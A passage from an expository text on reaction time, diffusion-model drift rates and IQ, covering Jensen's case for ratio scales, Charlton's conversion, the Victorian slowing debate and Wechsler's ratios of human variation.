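The diffusion model treats a decision as the gradual accumulation of noisy evidence (Lerche, von Krause and colleagues, 2020, *Diffusion Modeling and Intelligence*). The total moves up and down until it reaches one of two boundaries, and the person then gives the corresponding answer. The drift rate is the average speed at which the total moves towards the correct boundary. The distance between the boundaries is the amount of evidence the person requires, so it represents caution. Non-decision time covers everything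 else, mainly seeing the stimulus and pressing the button.

If the evidence starts halfway between the boundaries and the noise has a standard size of 1, two formulas describe the results:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−drift × boundary))

mean RT = non-decision time + boundary / (2 × drift) × (2 × P(correct) − 1)

The first formula is the same S-shaped curve as in the Rasch model, with drift multiplied by boundary in place of ability minus difficulty. The table applies both formulas to three invented people, each with a non-decision time of 300 milliseconds.

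| | Drift rate | Boundary | Correct | Mean reaction time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jill | 2 | 1.0 | 88% | 490 ms |
| Karl | 2 | 1.5 | 95% | 639 ms |
| Lena | 3 | 1.5 | 99% | 545 ms |

Jill has the shortest mean time, but Lena has the highest drift rate and takes longer only because she requires more evidence. Karl looks much slower than Jill, even though their drift rates are the same. A researcher with only the mean times would rank the three people in the wrong order. With the error rates and the spread of each person's times as well, the researcher can estimate all three quantities.

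The drift rate has no natural unit. *Cognitive Models in Intelligence Research* notes that researchers fix the size of the noise at a conventional value, such as 0.1 or 1, because the data can't determine it separately. A drift rate therefore expresses the strength of the signal relative to the noise, so a person could have a high one because of a strong signal or little noise.

### How strongly reaction time correlates with IQ

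People with shorter reaction times tend to have higher IQ scores, so the correlation between the two is negative. The largest review, *Intelligence and speed of information-processing* (Sheppard and Vernon, 2008), covers 172 studies with 53,542 participants. According to Der and Deary's account, its average correlations for reaction time ranged from −0.22 on simple tasks to −0.40 on tasks with eight choices.

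Der and Deary found that half of the 93 adult samples they examined had 73 people or fewer, and that the correlations between mental speed and IQ ranged from −0.61 to slightly above zero. In a sample of 73, chance could turn a true correlation of −0.3 into −0.1 or −0.5, so the variation may be largely noise.

Samples drawn from the general population give a firmer estimate. In 2001 Deary, Der and Ford reported on 900 people aged about 56 from the Glasgow area. Intelligence test scores correlated −0.31 with simple reaction time and −0.49 with four-choice reaction time. The 2017 study covered 2,196 people in three age groups, the oldest drawn from the same cohort as the earlier 900. Each participant did 20 simple trials and 40 choice trials, then had ten minutes to answer as many of 65 verbal and numerical questions as they could.

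| | Age 30 | Age 50 | Age 69 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People tested | 714 | 813 | 669 |
| Mean simple reaction time | 290 ms | 318 ms | 354 ms |
| Mean four-choice reaction time | 539 ms | 623 ms | 729 ms |
| Correlation of simple time with test score | −0.27 | −0.30 | −0.32 |
| Correlation of four-choice time with test score | −0.44 | −0.47 | −0.53 |

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variance in one measure that the other accounts for. In these samples, simple reaction time accounts for 7 to 10 per cent of the variance in test scores, and four-choice reaction time for 19 to 28 per cent. The second figure is remarkable for a task that involves pressing the button for the digit on a screen. Four-choice reaction time is still of little use for estimating an individual's IQ. With a correlation of −0.49, knowing a person's reaction time reduces the typical error of a guess from 15 IQ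 points to 13.

The intelligence test's time limit may also explain some of the correlation. Der and Deary point out that the limit makes the test partly one of speed, so a fast worker could do well on both measures without being better at reasoning.

### What changes the correlation

Many early studies used university students, who differ less in IQ than the general population does. This narrower range weakens the correlation between reaction time and IQ. If the true correlation is −0.49 and a group of students has half the normal spread of IQ, the expected correlation in that group is about −0.27. The Psychologist contrasts a mean correlation of −0.22 in reviews of decision time, or 5 per cent of the variance, with the 24 per cent in the population sample of 2001. It attributes such underestimates to restricted samples, though the two figures also come from different tasks.

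Mixing ages strengthens the correlation between speed and reasoning. Older adults are slower on average and get lower raw scores on reasoning tests, so a sample that includes young and old people will show a correlation between the two even if speed and reasoning are unrelated at every age. When Der and Deary pooled their three age groups, the correlation for four-choice reaction time was −0.58, stronger than in any single group. Adjusting for age weakened it to −0.49.

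Reaction time correlates more strongly with IQ on choice tasks than on simple ones, partly because choice times are measured more reliably. When people repeated Der and Deary's tests, their mean choice times correlated at 0.92 with the first set, but their simple times at only 0.67. The standard correction for unreliability narrows the gap at age 50 but does not close it, changing the correlation from −0.30 to about −0.37 for simple time and from −0.47 to −0.49 for choice time.

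Making a task more complex strengthens the correlation between mental speed and IQ only up to a point. Lerche and colleagues cite Jensen's finding that the correlation grows as mean response times rise from about 300 milliseconds to between 500 and 900, then falls once they exceed about 1,200. Jensen suspected that people use more varied strategies on longer tasks, so their response times depend more on strategy and less on mental speed.

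Der and Deary's results count against the common view that trial-to-trial variation in reaction time predicts intelligence as well as the average does, or better. People whose choice reaction times varied more scored lower, with correlations from −0.26 to −0.34, but people with slow averages also tend to have variable times. After the researchers removed the part of the variability that the average could predict, the correlations were between −0.12 and zero. For simple reaction time they were about −0.05, but this is weak evidence because the variability measure correlated at only 0.20 with itself on retesting.

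The worst performance rule is the finding that a person's slowest responses predict intelligence better than their fastest ones. A summary on a test vendor's forum, *A meta-analysis of the worst performance rule*, reports that 19 studies with nearly 3,800 participants support the rule. One explanation is that less intelligent people have more lapses of attention, which produce very slow responses. This explanation fits process overlap theory, in which attention is one of the general processes.

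The diffusion model can explain the rule without assuming any lapses. A low drift rate gives noise more time to push the evidence off course, which lengthens the slowest responses most. Lerche and colleagues cite an estimate that a change in drift rate typically moves the 90th percentile of a person's response times four times as far as the 10th, so a drop that adds 20 milliseconds to the quick responses adds about 80 to the slow ones. Changes in caution or non-decision time do not have this lopsided effect.

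For simple reaction time, the relationship is also nonlinear. Der and Deary found that hardly anyone's average falls below about 200 milliseconds. Reaction times vary much more among people with low test scores than among people with high ones, so a 20-millisecond difference doesn't correspond to the same difference in test score throughout the range.

### Does the Hick slope measure intelligence?

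A 1964 study by Erwin Roth seemed to confirm Hick's prediction that IQ would be related to the slope, but later work went against it. Der and Deary report that simple and choice reaction times are both more strongly related to test scores than the slope is. Simple reaction time corresponds to the intercept, which was supposed to be unrelated to intelligence.

Their figures show why a slope is likely to correlate only weakly with test scores. Subtracting simple reaction time from four-choice reaction time and dividing by two bits gives a rough slope, which averages about 125 milliseconds per bit at age 30. People who are fast on one task tend to be fast on the other, so the subtraction removes much of the difference between fast and slow people but keeps the measurement errors of both tasks. If we assume that the two times correlate at 0.5, the published averages and spreads imply a correlation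 of only about −0.16 between slope and test score. For the slope to correlate with test scores as strongly as simple reaction time does, the two times would have to correlate at more than 0.8, which is higher than their reliabilities allow.

This calculation is not a clean test of Hick's law, because the two tasks use different fingers. Bates and Stough (1998) also found some support for a link between slope and intelligence when they masked the lights on the Jensen box, so poor control of the task may have weakened the earlier results. But a correlation alone would not support the claim that the slope measures intelligence. The slope would also have to predict intelligence better than the averages researchers calculate it from, and it has not done so.

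### Drift rate and intelligence

Drift rate has correlated more strongly with intelligence. In 2007, Schmiedek and colleagues gave people eight short decision tasks and a set of reasoning tests, and found a correlation of 0.79 between drift rate and reasoning. This would mean that drift rate accounts for 62 per cent of the variance in reasoning, but the correlation isn't comparable with the −0.49 for four-choice reaction time because the researchers used structural equation modelling. This method estimates how two underlying factors would correlate without measurement error or effects specific to individual tests. The correlation between two actual scores would be lower.

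Other studies in Lerche and colleagues' review found weaker relationships. Schubert and colleagues combined the drift rates from three tasks, including Hick's and Sternberg's, and found a correlation of 0.50 with general intelligence. In their study, more intelligent people also had shorter non-decision times, with a correlation of −0.42, but several other studies did not find this. Schulz-Zhecheva and colleagues tested children and teenagers aged 8 to 18 on four easy decisions and found a correlation of 0.41 for drift rate. All the parameters of the model together accounted for 19 per cent of the variance. Schmitz and Wilhelm used two visual tasks and found correlations of only 0.29 and 0.15, the second of which could have been due to chance.

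The content of the tasks explains some of these differences. Ratcliff and colleagues measured IQ with a vocabulary test and a test of visual patterns. Drift rates from word tasks correlated with IQ at 0.53 and 0.55, but those from a task that involved judging quantities correlated at only 0.24.

Lerche and colleagues studied this question directly by giving 125 people an intelligence test and 18 decision tasks, with 100 test trials each. The tasks covered words, numbers and shapes, and were either quick (about 600 milliseconds) or slow (about 3,000). In one slow task, people saw scattered rectangles with red or blue borders and decided which colour enclosed the larger total area. The drift rates had a general factor strongly related to general intelligence. They also had separate factors for words, numbers and shapes, each closely related to the matching part of the intelligence test. Drift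 rates from the slow tasks accounted for some variance in intelligence that those from the quick tasks did not. The fall in correlation that Jensen saw on long tasks may therefore come from using mean times, which mix speed with caution and strategy.

These results are evidence against a single mental speed that a psychologist could measure with any task. A person's drift rate, like their test scores, depends partly on whether the task involves words or numbers.

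Drift rate and mean reaction time also change differently with age. An article for the British Academy describes a survey of thousands of people aged 18 to over 80, in which choice reaction time increased steadily from early adulthood. *Do Non-Decision Times Mediate the Association between Age and Intelligence* found that drift rates from many tasks rose until about age 30 and then declined. If both findings hold, people's responses slow during their twenties even as they get better at taking in evidence, so the slowing must come from greater caution or longer non-decision times.

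### Speed or efficiency

Researchers commonly call the drift rate "speed of information processing". Löffler, Frischkorn and colleagues (2024), in *The common factor of executive functions measures nothing but speed of information uptake*, found that drift rates from several tests of mental control reflected one common factor, which the title identifies with speed. Weigard, Molloy and colleagues (2026), in *The diffusion model’s drift rate parameter primarily reflects efficiency, rather than speed*, argue that "speed" is the wrong name for the drift rate. Someone who takes in a lot of information quickly but can't separate the relevant part from the rest will have a low drift rate, because the evidence moves only slowly towards the correct answer.

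To separate overall speed from efficiency, they used a model in which each possible answer has its own accumulator, and the first accumulator to reach a threshold determines the response. Overall speed is the average of the accumulators' rates, and efficiency is the correct accumulator's rate minus the wrong one's. Suppose one person has rates of 3 for the correct answer and 1 for the wrong one, and another has rates of 5 and 3. Both have an efficiency of 2, but the first person's overall speed is 2 and the second person's is 4.

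Weigard and colleagues applied this model and the diffusion model to data from 1,072 adults aged 22 to 35 and 9,284 children aged 9 and 10. The participants decided whether each picture in a series matched a target picture or, in a harder version, the picture shown two places earlier. They also took a separate set of cognitive tests, and the table shows how much of the variance in their total score on those tests each quantity accounted for.

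| | Efficiency | Overall speed |
|---|---|---|
| Adults, fixed target | 5.1% | less than 0.1% |
| Adults, two places earlier | 20.5% | 0.2% |
| Children, fixed target | 14.8% | 0.3% |
| Children, two places earlier | 20.2% | 0.6% |

In these four data sets, the drift rate had a correlation of more than 0.8 with efficiency but no more than 0.35 with overall speed. The pattern was similar but weaker in a third sample, of 226 adults recruited online who judged whether a display had more or fewer than 50 asterisks.

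The harder picture task tests working memory, and so does part of the total score, so some of the 20 per cent may reflect this overlap. The easier task mostly avoids this problem but gives smaller figures, especially for adults. The results also depend on whether the accumulator model describes reasonably well how people decide. It fitted the data well, but Weigard and colleagues acknowledge that a different process could have produced them.

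In Weigard and colleagues' simulations, mean reaction time depends mainly on overall speed, which was almost unrelated to cognitive scores. In Glasgow, however, mean four-choice reaction time accounted for about a quarter of the variance in intelligence test scores. This discrepancy may arise because efficiency also shortens reaction times to some extent, and because the time limit on the Glasgow intelligence test may have rewarded other kinds of speed. Nobody has yet shown that these two explanations are enough.

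*A comprehensive psychometrics of cognitive ability measures* (2026) extracted a common drift-rate factor from five tasks and found that it correlated with every other ability factor in the study, both when people first took the tests and when they repeated them. This newest evidence supports the link between drift rate and ability, but it does not settle whether to call drift rate speed or efficiency, because either would produce these correlations. The difference matters for building a scale because speed can be expressed in units of time, whereas efficiency depends on which information a particular task makes relevant.

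## Whether reaction times can give IQ differences a size

Arthur Jensen, who built the Jensen box, believed that reaction times could show how much people differ in intelligence, whereas IQ scores only rank them. Times in milliseconds have a true zero and a standard unit, so they could provide this measure if intelligence depends on mental speed. Jensen also made heavily disputed claims about differences in average intelligence between racial groups, which are a separate matter.

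### Jensen's case for milliseconds

In *Clocking the Mind*, Jensen (2006) accepts that ranks are good enough for most practical purposes. An employer who wants the ten best applicants doesn't need to know how far apart they are. But many scientific questions are about amounts, such as whether intelligence grows faster at five than at ten, whether children vary more in spelling or in arithmetic, or which of two genes has the larger effect. Jensen argues that scientists can't answer these questions with IQ scores.

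The American psychometrician Louis Thurstone tried to find a zero point for intelligence. He noticed that children's average test scores and the spread of their scores both increase with age, so he extended the curves back to the age at which the spread would vanish, a few weeks or months before birth, and took that as zero intelligence. On his scale, a newborn has about a tenth of the intelligence of a ten-year-old, who has about two-thirds of the intelligence of a twenty-year-old. Jensen doubts this result because it assumes that the scores already had equal intervals and that the tests measured a single trait at every age. The choice of zero is also doubtful, because everyone could have the same amount of intelligence without that amount being zero.

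Reaction times need no such extrapolation. The average 30-year-old and the average 69-year-old both have an IQ of 100, but in Der and Deary's Glasgow samples, simple reaction time was 22 per cent longer at 69 than at 30. According to the publisher of Jensen's book, his results on such tasks cover ages 3 to 80 at yearly intervals. In principle, researchers could use the same unit of time to compare people born a century apart.

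Jensen also lists advantages of reaction time that don't depend on its true zero. Researchers can repeat a reaction-time test every day because there are no answers to remember. They can also measure both brain activity and behaviour in milliseconds. He cites a 2005 study by Deary and Der in which reaction times predicted age at death better than IQ did, and IQ no longer predicted it after adjusting for reaction time. Jensen takes this as a sign that reaction time is closer to biology. But slow reactions might also be an early symptom of poor health, in which case the finding would be weak evidence about intelligence.

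At his most ambitious, Jensen (1982) thought a combination of speed measures might eventually predict nearly all the true variance in g. A single measure predicts much less; simple reaction time correlates at only about −0.3 with IQ.

### Charlton's conversion

The British medical academic Bruce Charlton worked out an IQ scale based on reaction time on his blog. He took the average reaction time for modern men, 250 milliseconds with a standard deviation of 47, from a review by Irwin Silverman, and assumed for the exercise that these figures described the whole population. He then matched each reaction time to the IQ with the same rank. The last column below restates his times as responses per second.

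| IQ | Reaction time | Responses per second |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 344 ms | 2.91 |
| 85 | 297 ms | 3.37 |
| 100 | 250 ms | 4.00 |
| 115 | 203 ms | 4.93 |
| 130 | 156 ms | 6.41 |

One IQ point corresponds to about 3 milliseconds on this scale. Since 344 milliseconds is 2.2 times 156 milliseconds, a person with an IQ of 130 would be 2.2 times as intelligent as a person with an IQ of 70. Charlton offered this ratio as speculation. He said it would make sense if and only if general intelligence meant something like the processing speed of the nervous system. Haier suspected that a ratio scale would require this kind of redefinition.

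The conversion matches the fastest people with the people who have the highest IQs, but at a correlation of −0.3 these are mostly different people. A better estimate predicts reaction time from IQ. For each standard deviation of IQ, the expected reaction time changes by only 0.3 of a standard deviation:

expected reaction time = 250 − 0.3 × 47 × (IQ − 100) / 15

People with an IQ of 130 should therefore average 222 milliseconds, and people with an IQ of 70 should average 278, or 1.25 times as long. Someone who reacts in 156 milliseconds has an expected IQ of 109.

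More reliable timing would not bring the ratio back up to 2.2. Random error in the times weakens the correlation and widens the spread by the same factor, so the two effects cancel in the formula. They do not cancel in the rank-matching method, which counts the error as part of the difference between people. If Silverman's times were as unreliable as the simple reaction times in Glasgow, removing the error would reduce Charlton's ratio from 2.2 to about 1.9.

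Charlton's ratio also depends on whose data he uses. *Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time* (Woods, Wyma and colleagues, 2015) reports a mean of 231 milliseconds and a standard deviation of 27 for 1,469 New Zealanders. Charlton's method turns these figures into a ratio of 1.6. The paper also lists the study of 900 people in the Glasgow area, with a mean of 358 and a standard deviation of 120, which gives a ratio of 5.1. For that ratio to hold, people with an IQ of 130 would have to react in 118 milliseconds. Jensen discards times below 150 milliseconds, because that is near the physiological limit and faster responses usually mean that the person moved before seeing the light.

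This limit is also a problem for Charlton's figures, in which a reaction time of 150 milliseconds corresponds to an IQ of 132. He accepted that his scale would plateau somewhere between 130 and 145. A mathematician with an IQ of 150 could then be rated no more intelligent than a colleague with an IQ of 135, regardless of their mathematical achievements.

### Milliseconds or responses per second

The steps from IQ 70 to 100 and from 100 to 130 are both 94 milliseconds. In responses per second, the lower step is 1.09 and the upper one is 2.41. The ratio between the top and bottom of the table is 2.2 in either unit, but the steps are equal only in milliseconds. Reaction times alone can't show which unit tracks intelligence, so they can't show whether the two steps are equal amounts of intelligence.

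Jensen would not accept the second unit. He calls the reciprocal of reaction time a "meaningless and improper measure", because a speed is an amount of something per unit of time and a bare reciprocal leaves out the amount. He does allow bits per second, the reciprocal of the slope in Hick's law. But that slope is a time per bit, so its reciprocal spaces people unequally in the same way.

The rate in bits per second also depends on the movement the task requires. Jensen gave 25 university students two forms of the Hick task. When they had to lift a finger and then press a button six inches away, their reaction time, measured up to the lift, rose by 26.0 milliseconds per bit. When they only had to lift the finger, it rose by 17.7 milliseconds per bit. These slopes correspond to 38 and 57 bits per second. If those rates measured how fast the students processed information, removing the button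 press would have made them process it about 50% faster.

A more basic difficulty is that zero is at the wrong end of the reaction-time scale. A reaction time of zero would mean infinite speed, and so presumably unlimited intelligence. No reaction time represents zero intelligence, because there is no longest possible time. To get a scale on which higher numbers mean more intelligence and zero means none, a psychologist has to take the reciprocal of each time, which Jensen forbids. Even then, the data don't show that halving the time means doubling the intelligence. Squaring every speed would keep the same zero but turn a ratio of 2.2 into 4.9. The choice between logits and strength raised the same problem for test scores.

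### Nerves, muscles and caution

Every reaction time includes the time signals take to travel from the eye to the brain and from the brain to the finger, and the time the finger takes to move. If 100 milliseconds of this delay were the same for everyone, subtracting it would reduce Charlton's extremes from 344 and 156 milliseconds to 244 and 56, and raise his ratio from 2.2 to 4.4. The ratio based on the correlation would rise from 1.25 to about 1.5. So a ratio of whole reaction times is hard to interpret even as a ratio of mental speeds.

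Jensen proposes measuring the parts of the reaction time separately. In addition to using his box, he suggests estimating the time needed to prepare the movement and subtracting it. Woods and colleagues similarly used a finger-tapping test to estimate how long each person took to press the button. Subtracting this left an average of 131 milliseconds for detecting the stimulus. Detection took about as long in people in their sixties as in people around 20, although the whole reaction time was 21 milliseconds longer in the older group. The slowing with age that looked like a clean ratio-scale comparison may therefore be mostly a slowing of movement.

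These subtractions, like Donders's, depend on the assumption that the parts of a reaction time add up. Woods and colleagues' data give some reason to doubt this, because people with longer movement times had shorter estimated detection times, with a correlation of −0.51. Such a correlation would arise if tapping overstated the movement part of a reaction for some people and understated it for others.

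Caution also changes reaction times. The New Zealanders who more often pressed the button too early had shorter reaction times, and the youngest group, which was the fastest, missed 6 per cent of the stimuli while the others missed about 3. On such an easy task the errors are too few to matter much. On harder tasks, which correlate better with IQ, a researcher can use the diffusion model to separate caution from how fast a person takes in information. But the model expresses that speed as a drift rate, which has no natural unit, so correcting for caution this way loses the advantage of measuring in milliseconds.

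### Does speed cause intelligence?

Height is another quantity with a true zero, and Jensen puts its correlation with IQ at about 0.2. If men average 175 centimetres with a standard deviation of 7, matching ranks pairs an IQ of 130 with a height of 189 centimetres and an IQ of 70 with 161. The ratio of the heights is 1.17, but nobody would conclude that a man with an IQ of 130 is 17 per cent more intelligent than one with an IQ of 70. Jensen points out that height and IQ are unrelated among siblings, which he takes as proof that neither affects the other.

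He could reply that mental speed is different because it is part of how thinking works. *Scoring Alternatives for Mental Speed Tests* describes one version of this idea, in which keeping information in mind and working on it compete for the same limited time, so a faster person can hold more. Other researchers treat working memory or the control of attention as the more basic cause, and Mashburn et al. (2023) find little agreement about which of them is right. The correlation between speed and intelligence fits all of these theories, so to choose between them, researchers have to change people's speed and see what happens to their intelligence.

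Schubert, Hagemann and colleagues (2018), in *Faster, but not smarter*, used nicotine to test whether greater mental speed causes greater intelligence. Participants did Sternberg's memory task and took intelligence tests in a double-blind experiment that compared nicotine, absorbed through the skin, with a placebo. Nicotine shortened reaction times on the memory task and brought forward the P3, a wave in the brain's electrical activity that follows a stimulus a person has to evaluate. The researchers found no effect on intelligence test performance. They concluded that greater speed does not cause greater intelligence, and suggested that the structure of the brain may influence both.

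The figures in the conference abstract *Faster equals smarter?*, by Schubert, Hagemann and colleagues, make the result less clear-cut. Each of the 47 participants was tested with both nicotine and the placebo. If nicotine had no effect, differences as large as those observed would occur by chance 2.6 per cent of the time for reaction times and 7.8 per cent of the time for test scores. The test-score result narrowly misses the conventional 5 per cent threshold.

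A real effect would also be hard to detect. If nicotine speeds people up by a third of a standard deviation, and a 0.4 correlation between speed and IQ is entirely causal, their IQs should rise by only two points. A study of 47 people could easily miss that. The experiment is stronger evidence against Charlton's conversion, which defines a 15-millisecond gain in speed as five IQ points.

An earlier experiment, reported in *Smoking and Raven IQ* (Stough, Mangan and colleagues, 1994), found the opposite. People scored significantly higher on a difficult test of visual patterns after smoking than in a non-smoking session. But smoking is harder to disguise than nicotine given through the skin, and if the participants were regular smokers, going without may have lowered their scores. Nicotine may also make people answer less carefully. In a Copenhagen study of 24 non-smokers, described in Science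 Norway's *Nicotine worsens processing ability*, it made people answer faster but less accurately. The earlier P3 in Schubert and colleagues' experiment suggests that their participants weren't only answering less carefully, since the timing of that wave doesn't depend on when the finger moves.

Neither experiment tests whether speed affects intelligence gradually. If van der Maas's theory of mutualism is right, a small advantage in speed could build up over childhood into a larger advantage in ability, which a dose of nicotine in adulthood would not reproduce. But then two adults with the same reaction time could differ greatly in ability, so reaction times still would not measure the size of the difference.

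### The Victorians and the Flynn effect

Jensen's promise that generations could be compared has been loosely tested. Galton used a pendulum device to time how fast people responded to the sight of a paper disc or the sound of a hammer. His data on some 17,000 people gave an average reaction time of around 185 milliseconds, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Does Thinking Fast Mean You’re Thinking Smarter?* In 2010 Silverman compared Galton's results with those of 14 studies from 1941 onwards. All but one had found slower reactions, and he thought faulty timers were unlikely to explain the difference, according to Mind Hacks' *Did the Victorians have faster reactions* (2018).

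Michael Woodley, Jan te Nijenhuis and Raegan Murphy then converted the slowing into IQ points. In *Were the Victorians cleverer than us?* (2013), they proposed that general intelligence had fallen because people with higher IQs were having fewer children. Big Think's *We may be getting dumber much faster than we think* gives their estimate as 1.23 points per decade, or 14 points since Victorian times. Charlton, who had made a similar argument, put the fall at about 1.5 points per decade and thought that differences in fertility alone probably could not explain such a fast decline.

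The number of IQ points that a slowing of 65 milliseconds represents depends heavily on the conversion. On Charlton's scale, Galton's average of 185 milliseconds is equivalent to an IQ of 121 today. If we instead predict IQ from reaction time with a correlation of −0.3, the same average gives an IQ of 106.

Critics questioned whether reaction times had slowed at all. Slate Star Codex's *The Wisdom of the Ancients* (2013) objected that one of the early groups with fast reactions consisted of University of Chicago students, while some of the modern figures came from large studies of the general population in Scotland and Australia. Woodley and colleagues answered with a sample from 1989 that, according to the blog post *Approx 1 SD decline in general intelligence since 1889 confirmed* (2013), matched Galton's almost perfectly and still showed the decline. Matching the samples makes the participants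 comparable, but the timing equipment could still differ.

Woods and colleagues report that the time a computer takes to display a stimulus and register a button press can add up to 100 milliseconds to a measured reaction time. On Charlton's scale, that would lower a person's estimated IQ by 32 points. Average simple reaction times in the modern studies they list range from 233 to nearly 400 milliseconds, a far larger difference than the one between Galton's visitors and later generations. They also cite recent studies that used mechanical timers and found times like Galton's.

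Woods and colleagues measured the delay in their own experiment by recording the screen with a light sensor and taking the mouse apart to simulate button presses electronically. The total delay was 18 milliseconds. Subtracting it reduced the New Zealanders' average from 231 milliseconds to 213, and the youngest group's to 200. Woods and colleagues concluded that people today process information as fast as the Victorians did. Woodley of Menie, te Nijenhuis and Murphy (2015) disagreed in a reply titled *The Victorians were still faster than us*.

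The averages alone give the reply some support, because Galton's groups between the ages of 18 and 60 averaged 181 to 189 milliseconds. But the remaining gap of about 28 milliseconds is small enough that differences in procedure could explain it. The New Zealanders, for example, had to respond to targets that appeared unpredictably to the left or right of where they were looking. Mind Hacks suggests that studies from the intervening years would be a better check, because if reactions had slowed steadily, people tested in the 1930s should fall about halfway between the Victorians and us. But there are few such studies.

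IQ tests show the opposite trend. Testers periodically update the norms to reset the average to 100, and people who take an older test scored by its original norms tend to average more than 100. This rise is called the Flynn effect, after James Flynn, who documented it in 14 nations in 1987. The gain has been about three points per decade since at least the Second World War, which would come to about 18 points between 1945 and 2004. Woodley and colleagues' estimate implies a loss of 7 points over the same period.

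The rise in test scores and the slowing of reactions could both be real. Longer schooling and greater familiarity with abstract puzzles might raise scores without raising g, and reactions might slow for reasons unrelated to intelligence. We can't test these explanations with the correlation between reaction time and IQ, because it comes from comparing people within one generation. About 91 per cent of the variance in simple reaction time among those people is unrelated to test scores, so many other causes could shift the average from one generation to the next.

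Standard equipment would at least let researchers measure whether reaction times change over the years. Jensen (2011) complained in *The theory of intelligence and its measurement* that laboratories all measured in milliseconds but used such different methods that their results couldn't be compared directly. His Institute of Mental Chronometry commissioned a standard device to solve this problem. If researchers tested a representative sample on it now and another in fifty years, they could calculate the percentage by which reactions had slowed or quickened. To convert that percentage into a change in intelligence, they would still need to know how large a difference in intelligence corresponds to a given difference in reaction time.

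## How far people differ on measures with a true zero

Reaction time is one of many measures with a true zero. Others include the number of digits a person can repeat, words they know or papers they publish. In the 1930s Wechsler collected dozens of such measures, of bodies as well as minds, to find out how far people differ. Most of his ratios between high and low performers were below 3. Other measures give ratios of 10, 1,000 or more.

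### Wechsler's ratios

For each trait, Wechsler ranked people from lowest to highest and divided the value for the 999th person in every thousand by the value for the 2nd. He left out the lowest and highest values because extremes are the most likely to contain errors. He avoided the standard deviation because hardly any of his data followed the bell curve.

He applied this method to some ninety studies, the smallest of about 200 people and the largest of 96,239 American soldiers. The mental abilities he covered included memory span and card sorting. These are some of his ratios:

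| Trait | Ratio of 999th to 2nd |
|---|---|
| Body temperature | 1.04 |
| Calcium in the blood | 1.26 |
| Height | 1.28 |
| Neck circumference | 1.53 |
| Carbon dioxide produced per minute | 1.54 |
| Pulse rate | 1.86 |
| High jump | 2.02 |
| IQ | 2.30 |
| Body weight | 2.44 |
| Card sorting | 2.50 |
| Learning a hard set of symbol substitutions | 3.81 |

The ratios tend to rise with the complexity of the trait, but they stay small. Wechsler concluded that people differ much less than we usually believe. He thought that even a genius has only slightly more capacity than a merely superior person, and that this advantage leads to a vast difference in what the two achieve.

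Wechsler also looked for a mathematical law behind the figures. A few years before his book, he had suggested that human differences never exceed a ratio of 2.718, the constant e. In the book he pointed to a cluster of ratios near 1.26 and its powers, 1.59, 2.00 and 2.52, though some ratios, such as those for pulse rate and IQ, fall between these values. The British psychologist William Stephenson, who reviewed the book in 1936, accepted the method but suspected that Wechsler was searching for perfection.

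### What the ratios depend on

Some of the ratios are misleading. The one for body temperature must come from Celsius or Fahrenheit readings, whose zero is arbitrary, because in kelvin it would mean that two people differed by about 12 °C. Measured from absolute zero, the ratio is below 1.01.

The figure for IQ has a similar fault. In 1935 an IQ was still a quotient of ages, so the ratio of two IQs compares mental ages rather than amounts of intelligence. On the deviation scale, which Wechsler adopted for his adult test in 1939, the 2nd and 999th people in a thousand score about 56 and 144, a ratio of 2.6, however much they differ in intelligence.

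Height and weight both have a true zero, but they give different ratios between the same two people. If everyone had the same build, weight would rise with the cube of height, so someone 1.28 times as tall as another person would weigh 2.1 times as much. It would be odd to ask which ratio shows how far people really differ in size.

The ratios also depend on which extreme cases are included. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* puts the full human range of height at a factor of about four, because it includes people whom Wechsler's cut-off leaves out. The cut-off matters even more for mental tasks, because some people can't do a given task at all, so the full range runs down to zero and the ratio is infinite. AI Impacts has the impression that these people are usually at the end of a continuous distribution, with no gap that would justify leaving them out. Small samples can also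 miss extreme cases. A study of 200 people has only about a one-in-three chance of including anyone from the lowest two in a thousand.

Stephenson objected mainly to the units. University College London gave an intelligence test to some 400 applicants a year, and he reported that the two people corresponding to Wechsler's extremes scored 50 and 400, a ratio of 8. He thought that a longer test and a wider range of people could raise the ratio into the hundreds. He accepted Wechsler's small ratios for physical traits but thought they probably didn't hold for mental ones.

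Hard questions can leave some people with a score of zero, which makes the ratio between the best and worst scores undefined. AI Impacts mentions a sitting of the Putnam competition, an American mathematics contest for undergraduates, in which a third of the entrants scored zero and one scored 100. Most of those who scored zero were probably well above average at mathematics, so a true zero on the score doesn't represent zero mathematical ability.

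### Digits and words

Digit span is the longest string of digits a person can repeat after hearing it once. Most adults manage between five and nine digits, so the top of this range is 1.8 times the bottom. This ratio depends on the unit. There are a billion possible nine-digit strings and 100,000 possible five-digit strings, so measuring span by the number of possible strings gives a ratio of 10,000.

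Practice can also greatly increase the span. Anders Ericsson, William Chase and Steve Faloon reported the best-known case in *Acquisition of a Memory Skill* (1980). Their subject, a student known as S.F., began with an ordinary span of seven digits and practised for about an hour a day, several days a week. The experimenters read him random digits at one per second and made the next string one digit longer after a success and one shorter after a failure. After about 230 hours of practice over about 20 months, he could repeat 79 digits.

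S.F., a keen runner, learned to hear groups of three or four digits as running times. He remembered 3492, for instance, as 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, close to the world record for the mile. Later he added ages and dates, and arranged the groups into larger groups. But when the experimenters switched from digits to letters, his span fell back to about six. His digit span had risen elevenfold, while his memory for anything he couldn't turn into a running time, an age or a date was about as good as before. Comparing him with an untrained student by digit span alone would overestimate the difference in their memories by about the same factor.

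Vocabulary is harder to inflate with a trick, because people have to learn words one by one. Marc Brysbaert and colleagues estimated in *How Many Words Do We Know?* (2016) that an average 20-year-old American native speaker knows 42,000 words, counting forms such as "run" and "running" as one. The estimates ranged from 27,000 for the lowest 5 per cent to 52,000 for the highest 5 per cent, a ratio of 1.9.

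This ratio is small partly because everyone knows the common words. If people learn words roughly in order of how common they are, and a tester ignores the 25,000 most common, the same two people would know 2,000 and 27,000 of the remaining words, a ratio of 13.5. The tester would have no reason to call either the full list or the shortened one the true measure of verbal ability. People also know words to different degrees, and Brysbaert and colleagues counted a word as known even if a person only recognised that it existed.

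### Practice needed to learn

The amount of practice a person needs to learn something might be closer to intelligence than what they already know. It has a true zero and a simple unit, one attempt. Koedinger, Carvalho and colleagues (2023), in *An astonishing regularity in student learning rate*, asked whether some students really learn faster than others. They used 1.3 million attempts by nearly 7,000 learners, in 27 sets of data from tutoring programs, online courses and educational games. Their model resembles the Rasch model, with an ability that grows through practice:

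log-odds of a correct answer = starting level + learning rate × number of earlier attempts

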